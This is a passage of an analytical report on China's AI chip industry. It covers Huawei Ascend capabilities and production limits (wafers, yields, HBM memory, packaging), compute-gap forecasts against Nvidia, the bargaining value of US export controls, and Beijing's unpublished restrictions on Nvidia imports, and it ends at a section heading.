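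No million-processor machine exists. In a press release of 17 September, carried by Media OutReach Newswire, Huawei said that deployment of a cluster of 256,000 cards was already under way, and Xu said in the press session that it was being deployed and tested. On paper it would have the TPP of about 130,000 H200s, a little under half of what the Council on Foreign Relations gave for the largest American data centre in December 2025. At a third of its rated 8-bit speed, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. If it works as described, Chinese companies will be able to assemble a large training cluster. The design doesn't make any single chip faster, and it requires Huawei to produce more chips, optical parts and switches. Power supply is another practical limit, and Liao considered about 200,000 chips a relatively conservative size given the power available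 to a single data-centre site in China.

### CUDA and CANN

Developers usually write a model in PyTorch, a framework in which they describe the calculations in general terms. Each type of chip needs its own small programs, called kernels, to carry out those calculations. Nvidia supplies well-tuned kernels through CUDA, which it has been building since the 2000s. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. If CANN lacks a good kernel for part of a model, either the model runs slowly or engineers have to write the kernel themselves.

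Code written for CUDA was a poor fit for earlier Ascend chips. Nvidia's chips let a programmer write instructions for one thread, which the chip then applies to many pieces of data at once. Earlier Ascend chips worked on regular blocks of data and read memory in 512-byte chunks, which is wasteful when a program needs small, scattered items. The 950 supports both ways of programming and reads memory in 128-byte chunks. Huawei has also released CANN Next, which imitates CUDA, and Wccftech considers it one reason customers find the 950PR more attractive than earlier chips. In 2025 Xu promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of the year, which would let customers fix faults without waiting for Huawei.

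ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports HiSilicon's claim that software, rather than hardware, was the main obstacle for Ascend, and that this has changed in the past 18 months. New model designs have forced developers to rethink their software anyway, and leading laboratories now consider CUDA less important than they did two years ago. HiSilicon has an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek has published tools that make Ascend easier for other developers to use, which suggests that it plans to keep using the chip.

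The barrier is lower for inference because many companies run the same few open models. Once someone has adapted a model to Ascend, everyone else can use the result. A lab training a new model often changes the design as it goes, and each change may need new kernels.

### Running models on Chinese chips

Huawei says its chips have carried part of DeepSeek's traffic since early 2025. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* called reports that DeepSeek itself used the 910C "thinly sourced". Xu later said Huawei's cloud business had worked around the clock to support DeepSeek's growing traffic, and that its engineers had spent January to April making sure the 910B and 910C could keep up. Xu's account establishes that Huawei offered DeepSeek's models on its own chips, but it doesn't show how much of the total traffic those chips handled.

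By 2026 the evidence was better. Jordamøn reports that the 950PR supports inference for DeepSeek V4. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports that the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, supports V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told Tao's newspaper, the Global Times, that chips from Huawei and Cambricon could already handle many inference tasks. The Global Times is state-run and has reason to promote Chinese chips, but anyone can check the vLLM claim.

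A chip that can run a model isn't necessarily economical. Chen described inference on large language models as the H200's main strength, probably because its memory bandwidth, three times the 950PR's in the table, lets it write answers faster. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the same newspaper that a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200, had forced companies to revise their plans to use them for inference. Those companies had evidently preferred the H200 even with Chinese chips on the market. Ma thought a long halt would speed up the move to domestic chips as the performance gap narrowed.

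### Training models on Chinese chips

Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascend, which proves that models can be trained on the chips. But Huawei has its own engineers to fix problems and a commercial reason to persist, so DeepSeek is a better test. DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascend in 2025 ended in a delayed model.

In July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) drew the same distinction between the wider market and the most demanding work. Xu implied something similar in September when he said that the 950DT had done well in training tests and that a lot of training would use it "starting from next year". Huawei would hardly describe this as a future development if China's leading developers were already training their best models on Ascend.

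The remaining difficulty probably lies in reliability and the links between chips as well as in arithmetic. During inference, a fault in one chip can spoil a request, which the operator then repeats, but during training it can interrupt the run across the whole cluster. Slow links also do more harm in training, where thousands of chips must stay synchronized. Huawei's latest systems address both problems, but the published evidence that they succeed comes from Huawei.

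### Other Chinese chipmakers

Li says Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, have a growing role as suppliers alongside Huawei. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 has about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's 2020 chip, the A100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That is roughly a quarter of the H200's arithmetic speed but more than the H20's. Sugon, a server maker and Hygon's largest shareholder, exhibited a 100,000-card cluster at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes it as the first of its size produced in China.

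These companies give Chinese buyers more choice, but they also split software development across incompatible chips. Cambricon builds its hardware and software around its own instruction set, so a kernel written for Ascend doesn't run on its chips. This may be less of a problem for T-Head because Alibaba, which also develops models and runs a cloud service, can adapt its software to T-Head's chip.

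### Where relief has lost value

For recommender systems and for prefill, the 950PR is better than the H20 on paper. An offer to resume H20 sales would now appeal to China mainly because it would provide more chips, or because some companies still prefer CUDA. An offer of H200s is still worth more, especially for training and for generating answers quickly. The H200's advantage in quality should shrink as the 950DT becomes available and could largely disappear if the 960DT performs as promised. Access to Nvidia's newest chips has lost the least bargaining value. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that opening sales of the H200 would narrow the gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one it could sell to China from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold, so Washington would still have better chips to offer.

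As Chinese chips improve at inference, relief from US controls also becomes less valuable for training. When a company moves its chatbot to Ascend chips, it can use the Nvidia chips that ran the chatbot to train its next model. It can free up only as many Nvidia chips as it already owns or rents, and it needs enough Chinese chips to serve the chatbot's users.

If a leading developer other than Huawei trains its best model on the 950DT in 2027, China will have much less reason to make concessions for the H200's quality. Xu expects such training to happen, and told journalists that it would be limited by how many chips Huawei could supply.

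## How much computing power China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Making an accelerator takes several stages, and a shortage at any stage limits how many Huawei can finish. A foundry prints circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer, cuts the wafer into dies and discards the defective ones. A memory maker supplies stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging company joins the dies and memory into a finished chip. Until recently Huawei got many of its dies from TSMC and most of its memory from South Korea, so its past sales are a poor guide to what China can make by itself.

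### Printing circuits without the best machines

A foundry that can print finer patterns can fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, into the same area. Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to split each fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another. Each extra exposure takes machine time, so SMIC finishes fewer wafers, and more chips fail because each exposure must line up almost perfectly with the one before.

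SMIC has still improved. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, SMIC's newest process. The circuits were denser than before, but the chip was still much less efficient than foreign ones, and Lee classes N+3 as a 7-nanometre process, not the 5-nanometre process some reports had suggested. According to Epoch AI, N+3 fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest accelerators. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only 20% denser, and doubts that China will have its own extreme-ultraviolet machines before 2030.

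SMIC also has far less capacity to make advanced chips than TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the first figure conservative. Rhodium Group calculated in August 2026 that TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometres was over 11 times the combined 7-nanometre capacity of SMIC and Huawei.

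### How many dies work

The share of dies that work is called the yield. It depends on how many fatal defects the process leaves and on how large each die is, since a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, then for a die of A square millimetres

yield = e^(−D × A)

The share of dies that work falls as dies get larger. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those work, only 12% of dies made with the same process would work at 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size that fits in one exposure.

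The same formula may explain why Huawei's 950 has a lower TPP than the older 910C. The 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 uses two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work. A standard wafer has room for roughly 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller, so it would provide enough working dies for seven 910Cs or about 25 of the 950s. Although each 950 is weaker, SMIC would get more than twice as much computing power from a wafer by making them. The real yields are secret, and manufacturers can use some defective dies by switching off the damaged part, but smaller dies have the advantage at any similar defect rate.

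If each wafer yielded 25 chips, making 1.5 million accelerators a year would take 5,000 wafers a month, about a ninth of SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025. If the yield were a third as high, Huawei would need 15,000 wafers a month, still only about a third of that capacity. SemiAnalysis similarly forecast in 2025 that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production by the end of the year.

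Huawei's smaller rivals could be short of wafers even while Huawei has enough, because its phone processors need the same 7-nanometre production lines at SMIC. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this limited capacity as a more immediate obstacle than Chinese companies' ability to design chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. That figure is weak evidence of a 7-nanometre shortage, because it covers the whole company and most of SMIC's output is older types of chip. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes Chinese foundries' good results in early 2026 to those older types and finds that the foundries still lag in lithography, high-end measuring equipment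 and the most advanced chips.

Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 range from enough dies for 1.2 million Ascend accelerators to enough for more than 6 million. Ascend gets a quarter of China's 7-nanometre wafers in the lowest scenario, and half of them, with a yield of 50%, in the highest. Doubling the wafers would only double the output, so the lowest scenario must assume a yield of about 20%. Huawei could therefore gain more by reducing defects than by taking wafers from other customers.

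New factories could raise the total further. Tom's Hardware reports that plants dedicated to Huawei could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines do now. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that turning a wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes about eight months, compared with three months for a similar chip at TSMC.

### The TSMC stockpile

Much of Huawei's earlier growth came from dies it obtained from TSMC through Sophgo. SemiAnalysis estimated, according to The Decoder, that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024, would ship 805,000 in 2025, and had stockpiled over 2.9 million TSMC dies. Each Ascend of that period used at most two dies, so the stockpile was enough for both years' estimated shipments. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found TSMC dies and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

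SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies by about mid-2026. SMIC would have to replace those dies before it could increase total output, so slower output growth in 2026 than in 2025 could still be a larger achievement for Chinese factories.

### Memory is the tightest limit

To make HBM, a manufacturer grinds dies of ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, runs copper connections through them and bonds them into a stack. One bad layer can ruin the stack, so a modest difference in quality can produce a very large difference in output. If each layer of an eight-layer stack has a 95% chance of being sound, 66% of the stacks will work, but if the chance is 85%, only 27% will.

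In Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), two people familiar with the plans of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, said that only 20 to 30% of its HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. HBM3E is the type of memory in the H200, but in tests CXMT's version performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. CXMT still planned to start limited production by the end of 2026 because Chinese chipmakers couldn't get enough memory elsewhere.

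Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the American control on HBM took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them and will use up the last of its stock in 2026. Chinese companies also buy smuggled HBM, which according to Reuters can cost several times the normal price. Epoch AI estimates how much is smuggled from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, a method it calls highly speculative.

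Huawei has reduced its dependence on HBM by using cheaper memory in the 950PR, which leaves the scarce HBM for the 950DT. The cheaper memory is probably similar to the low-power DRAM in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Epoch AI also assumes that the first 950DTs will carry 96 gigabytes of HBM instead of the advertised 144, so the same supply would be enough for 50% more chips.

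In SemiAnalysis's figures, which Epoch AI uses, CXMT's use of wafers for HBM rises from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. If its yield also doubled between 2026 and 2028, its usable output would grow nearly sevenfold. But making more HBM leaves CXMT fewer wafers for ordinary memory, which has become very profitable during the global shortage. Still, those profits and a share sale in July 2026 have given it money to build more factories.

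The consultancy Futurum is more optimistic about CXMT's technology. Its report *Escape Velocity* places CXMT one product generation behind SK Hynix and expects it to ship the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026, with HBM4, the next generation, planned for 2027. Reuters' account of samples, low yields and HBM3-like performance suggests that this schedule may be too optimistic. Even so, Futurum agrees with Epoch AI and Rhodium that the supply of memory stacks, rather than dies, limits Huawei's output.

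### Putting the package together

A packaging company mounts the dies and memory on an interposer, a base with thousands of fine connections. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of 910C packages succeed. Each failed package wastes two good dies and eight stacks of memory, an especially serious loss when memory is scarce.

Packaging is otherwise one of China's strengths. Companies such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and American controls don't cover many of the machines used. Huawei plans to make its 970 accelerator, due in 2028, four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's process will improve too little to account for that, so Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies and more dies in each package.

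Using more silicon makes each chip faster, but it doesn't increase the computing power China gets from a wafer. Memory is a similar limit. The 960DT should be twice as fast as the 950DT, but it also has twice the advertised memory, so a fixed supply of HBM would be enough for only half as many 960DTs as 950DTs, and their total speed would be about the same. The faster chip is easier to build into a large training system, but it adds little to China's total computing power while memory is scarce.

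Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's limits by stacking one layer of logic on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. If 70% of small phone dies work, both dies in a two-layer stack will work about half the time. With 800-square-millimetre dies and the 12% yield from the earlier example, both will work less than 2% of the time, and bonding failures would lower that further. Huawei is starting with phones and, according to Epoch AI, will not use the method in an Ascend until 2030.

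### Output in 2026

To compare different chips, analysts convert them into a common unit, usually the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. A million chips that each have 60% of the power of an H100 equal 600,000 H100s:

1,000,000 × 0.60 = 600,000

Epoch AI bases its estimate for Huawei on the supply of memory. The following breakdown comes from applying Epoch's conversion, which uses the chips' rated speeds, to each group.

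| Accelerator | Source of memory | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The average is 59% of an H100. It is close to the 60% that DeepSeek's researchers reported for the 910C only by coincidence, because they measured performance in use and Epoch AI compares ratings. By rating, a 910C counts as about 80% of an H100. If it delivers 60% in practice, Huawei's total falls to about 800,000.

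Chips with Chinese memory account for roughly 500,000 of the 880,000 H100 equivalents, but chips with Chinese HBM account for only 120,000. Huawei's domestic supply therefore included many accelerators suited to prefill but few suited to training.

Other estimates can look closer to Epoch AI's than they are. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, describes a plan for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including dies already in stock. At two dies each, that would make about 800,000 accelerators, roughly half Epoch AI's number. Huawei seems to have done better than it expected then, since Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company now expects to ship 1.5 million units. But neither this figure nor Epoch AI's estimate is a fully independent check on Huawei, because the first is the company's own expectation and the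 second relies on assumptions about smuggling and yields.

There is no reliable count of China's total production. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, the company most often mentioned after Huawei, aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026. If each performs like its Siyuan 590, which is about a quarter as powerful as an H100, they would add 125,000 H100 equivalents. But Cambricon must compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and for memory, so it may miss its target. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing power at 80%, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, so by that estimate China makes about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia.

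### Checking the Council's forecast

In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations published two forecasts of Huawei's output. The middle case was 400,000 accelerators in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and the high case was double that each year. Even in the high case, Huawei's computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the middle case, it would fall from under 3% to 1% by 2027.

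The high case has been more accurate so far. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 accelerators for 2025. SemiAnalysis had already projected about that many when the Council described the number as double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI's figure for 2026, 1.5 million, is halfway between the two cases. Huawei's share of computing power is just under 4%, though Epoch AI's margin of error extends to 6%. That share almost exactly matches the Council's high case, partly because Nvidia made fewer chips than the 6.75 million the Council had assumed.

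The Council's middle case therefore underestimated Huawei's volume, but the Council was right about the scale of the gap. Its prediction for 2027 can't be judged yet. The Council assumed that Huawei would make only 950s that year, but Huawei has since moved the faster 960DT up to early 2027. Somala and Bye (2026) mention the accelerated schedule in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, the summary of Epoch AI's study, but still consider Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

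In the Council's high case, Huawei's output grows from about 640,000 H100 equivalents in 2025 to 2 million in 2027, measured at the chips' rated speeds, although its share falls. That growth would reduce the value of relief from US chip controls. The Council considers a case in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in one year, which would be nearly three times China's total output in 2026 but only one and a half times Huawei's 2027 output in the high case.

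After that, forecasts depend mostly on memory. Epoch AI calculates how far Huawei would trail Nvidia if it used only Chinese HBM:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers. It also gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total computing power is about 200 times as large. By 2028, Nvidia would have only 11 times as much memory but get 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, leaving it about 100 times ahead. Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would then be around 1 million H100 equivalents, little more than its total output from all HBM sources in 2026.

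That estimate may be too low, because it leaves out accelerators with slower memory. Huawei's revised roadmap includes the 960PR, due in late 2027, with only a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth. This suggests Huawei will keep making such chips after the 950PR, though Epoch AI sees no sign of that in Huawei's plans. At the 960PR's rated speed, 750,000 of them would add about 750,000 H100 equivalents. Huawei's output would still be only about 2% of Nvidia's in 2028, but this would nearly double what Huawei could make without foreign memory.

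### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

Besides each year's output, China can use accelerators from earlier years and the Nvidia chips that its companies have bought, smuggled or rented. The compute gap in the scenarios that Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026 is much smaller than Nvidia's lead over Huawei in annual production, both because the scenarios include these chips and because Nvidia sells many of its chips outside the United States.

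In the first scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American accelerators through large American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027, then falls by 2030 to 5 to 1 with weak growth in Chinese production or 3 to 1 with strong growth. In the second, strict enforcement doubles the gap from 6 to 12 in 2027, and by 2030 it is 17 with weak growth or 5 with strong growth.

Both scenarios assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated renting. This is probably why the gap widens at first even in the more permissive scenario, since Chinese companies would lose their unofficial supply before approved supply fully replaced it. Rhodium considers a muddled path between the two more likely than either, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes among Trump's advisers could keep Washington from committing to one policy.

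In 2027, American policy matters most. Managed access would give Chinese firms about 70% more compute than strict enforcement if American compute were the same in both scenarios. Chinese factories can't make up the difference that quickly, because an Ascend chip takes eight months to make, counting from the start of the wafer.

In 2030, China would trail the United States in computing power by 5 to 1 if Washington allowed managed access to American chips and Chinese production was weak. The gap would be the same if Washington strictly enforced its controls and Chinese production was strong. Successfully expanding its own production would therefore be worth about as much to China as the access Washington could offer.

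Chinese production matters so much in the later years because most of the accelerators China will use in 2030 don't exist yet. Suppose American compute doubles every year from 2027 to 2030, and strict enforcement leaves China with a twelfth of the American total in 2027. China would then need almost six times its 2027 compute to have a seventeenth of the American total in 2030, and 19 times to have a fifth. The accelerators it already had in 2027 would make up less than a fifth of its 2030 total in the first case and about a twentieth in the second. With imports and rentals blocked, Chinese factories would have to supply nearly all the rest.

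Electricity is unlikely to stop China from expanding its computing power. Rhodium's August study found that by 2030 China could power the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia-equipped data centres, even after allowing for the much higher power use of Huawei's equipment.

Rhodium's stronger production case is ambitious compared with Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month at the end of 2030, a figure it calls optimistic, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year, 14 to 20 times its output in 2026. That would be 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The two studies measure different things, but a gap of 5 to 1 under strict enforcement would probably require Chinese memory makers to meet almost all their targets, or American growth to slow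 sharply.

### Which control keeps its value longest

An offer of H200s will probably lose its bargaining value first. In 2026, 3 million H200s would almost quadruple China's annual supply of new compute. If Huawei's output reached Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030, the same shipment that year would increase the supply by at most a quarter.

Easing the controls on memory may be worth the most in 2026 and 2027. The smaller version of the 950DT needs four stacks of HBM, so a million imported stacks would let Huawei finish up to 250,000 more accelerators, about as many as China's own HBM supports in 2026. Washington could release memory in batches, as it could with chips. But the stacks would go straight to Huawei, the company the United States has tried hardest to hold back. Imported stacks would also become less valuable around 2028 if CXMT expands as Epoch AI expects. If CXMT's yields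 stay near 25%, the control will keep its value for longer.

The controls on chipmaking machines are likely to keep their value longest, because they hold back both SMIC and CXMT. Foreign toolmakers still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market, according to Rhodium, a larger share than the CSIS figures imply. Since mid-2024, the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China have fallen by about 3% a year, while those of the five largest Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36% a year. If the whole market followed those trends, Chinese companies would have nearly half of it by mid-2029.

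Chinese toolmakers will not gain equally in every type of machine. The US put Yangtze Memory Technologies, which makes flash memory for storage, on its Entity List in 2022. The company has since bought more than half of its machines from Chinese suppliers and recovered to 13% of the world market. But making flash memory relies mainly on etching and deposition, which remove and add thin layers of material. It relies much less on advanced lithography, where the controls should last longest.

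Lithography machines are hard to use in a bargain because they can print chips for many years after delivery, so Washington would give up much of its advantage at once by allowing their sale. Servicing and spare parts are easier to trade, because factories need them continually and a supplier can stop providing them. The MATCH Act would press Japan and the Netherlands to restrict both. Without maintenance, China's foreign machines would gradually deteriorate, but China could respond by restricting tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, all of which toolmakers need.

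### Signs of a faster Chinese expansion

CXMT's yield is the most important number to watch. If it rises above 50% in 2027 while the company devotes more than the expected 55,000 wafers a month to HBM, Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 will be too low. Falling prices would be an earlier sign of growing supply. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies had raised the prices of their accelerators by 20 to 50% as memory became more expensive. If those prices and the premium on smuggled HBM both fell while demand stayed strong, Chinese memory would probably be reaching the market in large quantities.

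Teardowns could show whether new Ascends contain Chinese or foreign HBM, and would reveal the size of the dies. If Huawei returned to dies of 600 square millimetres or more in a chip it sells in large numbers, that would suggest that SMIC had cut its defect rate. Orders for packaging machines are a less reliable guide. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of machines that bond dies together, rose from 27% to 45% during 2025, but Chinese companies may have been stocking up in case of new controls.

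The clearest evidence would be Huawei shipping more than 4 million accelerators in 2027 without a new supply of foreign memory, which would exceed even the Council's high case. That evidence will come late, because a wafer that enters production in April may not become a finished Ascend accelerator until December.

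## Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia and what Chinese firms still want

In early November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large imports to the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says Chinese technology companies wanted the chips. The stockpile's rated computing power was more than half that of all the accelerators China was likely to make that year. If Beijing turns away that much compute when Washington permits the sale, offering more chips may win few concessions from Beijing in talks on AI. Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept ordering, renting and smuggling American chips.

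### Beijing's measures in 2025

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the company announced that it could sell the H20 to China again. The CAC required Nvidia to supply documents and explain whether the chip had "backdoors", hidden features that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. In a public notice of the summons, the CAC cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to report their location, but it didn't forbid anyone to buy the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

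In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for work connected with the government or national security. Beijing didn't publish the notices. In some, officials reportedly asked companies why they needed the H20 when Chinese alternatives existed, so the notices worked more as a warning than a ban.

It is hard to say how many sales the warning prevented. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late August that a few Chinese customers had received American licences for the H20 in recent weeks but that Nvidia had shipped nothing under them, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia and the US government had not yet settled how the company would hand over 15% of the revenue. Either that delay or Beijing's warning could explain the lack of shipments.

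The next instruction was firmer. Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025) describes it as a ban on "certain Nvidia chips", imposed on 17 September. The Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The CAC issued no public order, so the instruction formally applied only to the companies that received it, but a large Chinese internet company can't easily ignore its main regulator.

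Huawei presented its three-year chip plan the following day, when Nvidia was under "mounting pressure in China" (Caixin Global, 2025). The timing may have been a coincidence, because Huawei was speaking at its annual conference. Tencent said it had "fully adapted" its AI infrastructure to Chinese hardware, Semafor reported.

In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers at major Chinese ports were checking chip shipments closely. They first checked for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, to make sure companies had stopped ordering them, and later extended the checks to other advanced chips, including smuggled ones. Beijing did not announce the checks, which in effect helped enforce the American controls.

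Reuters reported in November that the Chinese government had told data-centre projects receiving state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Reuters' sources did not say which agency had given the instruction, and Beijing didn't publish it. The instruction did not cover data centres built entirely with private money, but local governments subsidise many Chinese data centres, so it probably affected a large part of the market.

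Of these measures, Beijing made only the July summons public. Keeping guidance unpublished makes it easier for Beijing to change its mind, since officials can relax the guidance for one company at a time without announcing a concession. It also makes Beijing's policy hard for American negotiators to interpret.

### The H200 in 2026

When the American rule permitting H200 sales took effect in January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told customs agents the chip could not enter the country. Officials also told technology companies not to buy it unless they had to, but Beijing again published nothing about the restrictions.

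By July Beijing was ready to make exceptions. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek, buy limited numbers of Nvidia chips, but each would have to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't meet its needs. According to The Information, a technology publication cited by AsiaOne, the approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use the Nvidia chips for training and to favour Chinese processors for inference.

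In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the number of H200s shipped under the new licences was still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). He was referring to both mainland China and Hong Kong, so nearly all of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong must have arrived in the following four months.

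ByteDance and Tencent received their first Nvidia H200 deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. At about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, 600,000 H200s would draw 600 megawatts, a large load for one crowded city.

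By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to one of Reuters' sources. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 had entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales.

The United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers. If each could buy 100,000 chips, Washington was allowing up to a million. Beijing planned to admit fewer than a fifth of that total, and about 4% of it had arrived.

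### Beijing's reasons

The CAC's stated security concern is plausible. American lawmakers had proposed tracking exported chips, and a government can't easily prove that a foreign processor has no hidden functions. But Beijing has sorted purchases largely by task. If security were its main worry, it would probably have kept Nvidia's chips out of sensitive institutions and let ordinary companies use them for anything. DeepSeek may use H200s to train models, which are among China's most valuable AI assets, while officials steer the routine work of answering users' questions to Chinese chips. This division matches the strengths and weaknesses of Huawei's chips.

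Fear of dependence explains the pattern better. The US halt to H20 sales in April 2025 alarmed Beijing, and officials began pressing companies to switch to domestic accelerators, according to ServerNews. Eric Xu of Huawei conceded that Chinese chips were slower than imported ones but said customers could count on getting them. He added that people in China would not accept outsiders deciding whether they could have a product. Xu has a commercial interest in this argument, but Washington's reversals on the H20 supported it.

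Beijing also wants to secure a market for Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on existing orders for the 950PR.

Protection does little for Huawei's sales in the short run, however, because Huawei already sells everything it can make. Xu admitted that it couldn't meet demand even in China. Turning away an H200 in 2026 therefore usually left a Chinese company with less compute, without adding an Ascend sale. Huawei benefits later if customers who can't get Nvidia's chips rewrite their software for Ascend and remain customers until Huawei can supply more. Smaller chipmakers with weaker products may gain sooner, since buyers who can't get an Ascend may settle for one of theirs.

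### Is the refusal a bargaining position?

Some of the evidence fits a different explanation, that Beijing is turning down weaker chips to get better ones. China discouraged purchases of the H20, and within months Washington offered the much stronger H200. China then kept most H200s out, perhaps hoping to be offered Blackwell, the next generation. China can ask for more if it seems content with Huawei's chips, and its unpublished guidance would be easy to drop once Washington made an acceptable offer.

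A negotiator who wanted to look indifferent might leave 600,000 chips idle for a while despite the expense, so the cost of the refusal doesn't settle the question.

Beijing's rationing of the H200 is more informative. A government only holding out for better chips would have little reason to distinguish training from inference, or to make DeepSeek explain why it couldn't use Ascend. Those conditions make sense if officials want to import only what Chinese companies can't yet supply. Analysts quoted by Feng describe the July exceptions as a "middle-ground solution" that would ease a temporary shortage of chips for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. The instruction to state-funded data centres is also a strange bargaining tactic, because a project that has rebuilt its plans around Ascend can't cheaply switch back when Washington improves its offer.

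In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Beijing was therefore bargaining over the chip controls, but to get a component that Huawei needs and that would make China less dependent on Nvidia.

Beijing's refusal looks mainly like industrial policy, with some bargaining advantage as a by-product. An American offer of Blackwell chips, which Washington has not made, would be a good test. Beijing would let companies buy them in large numbers if it were holding out for better chips, but would ration them as it has rationed the H200 if it cared more about avoiding dependence on US chips.

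### What companies ordered and paid

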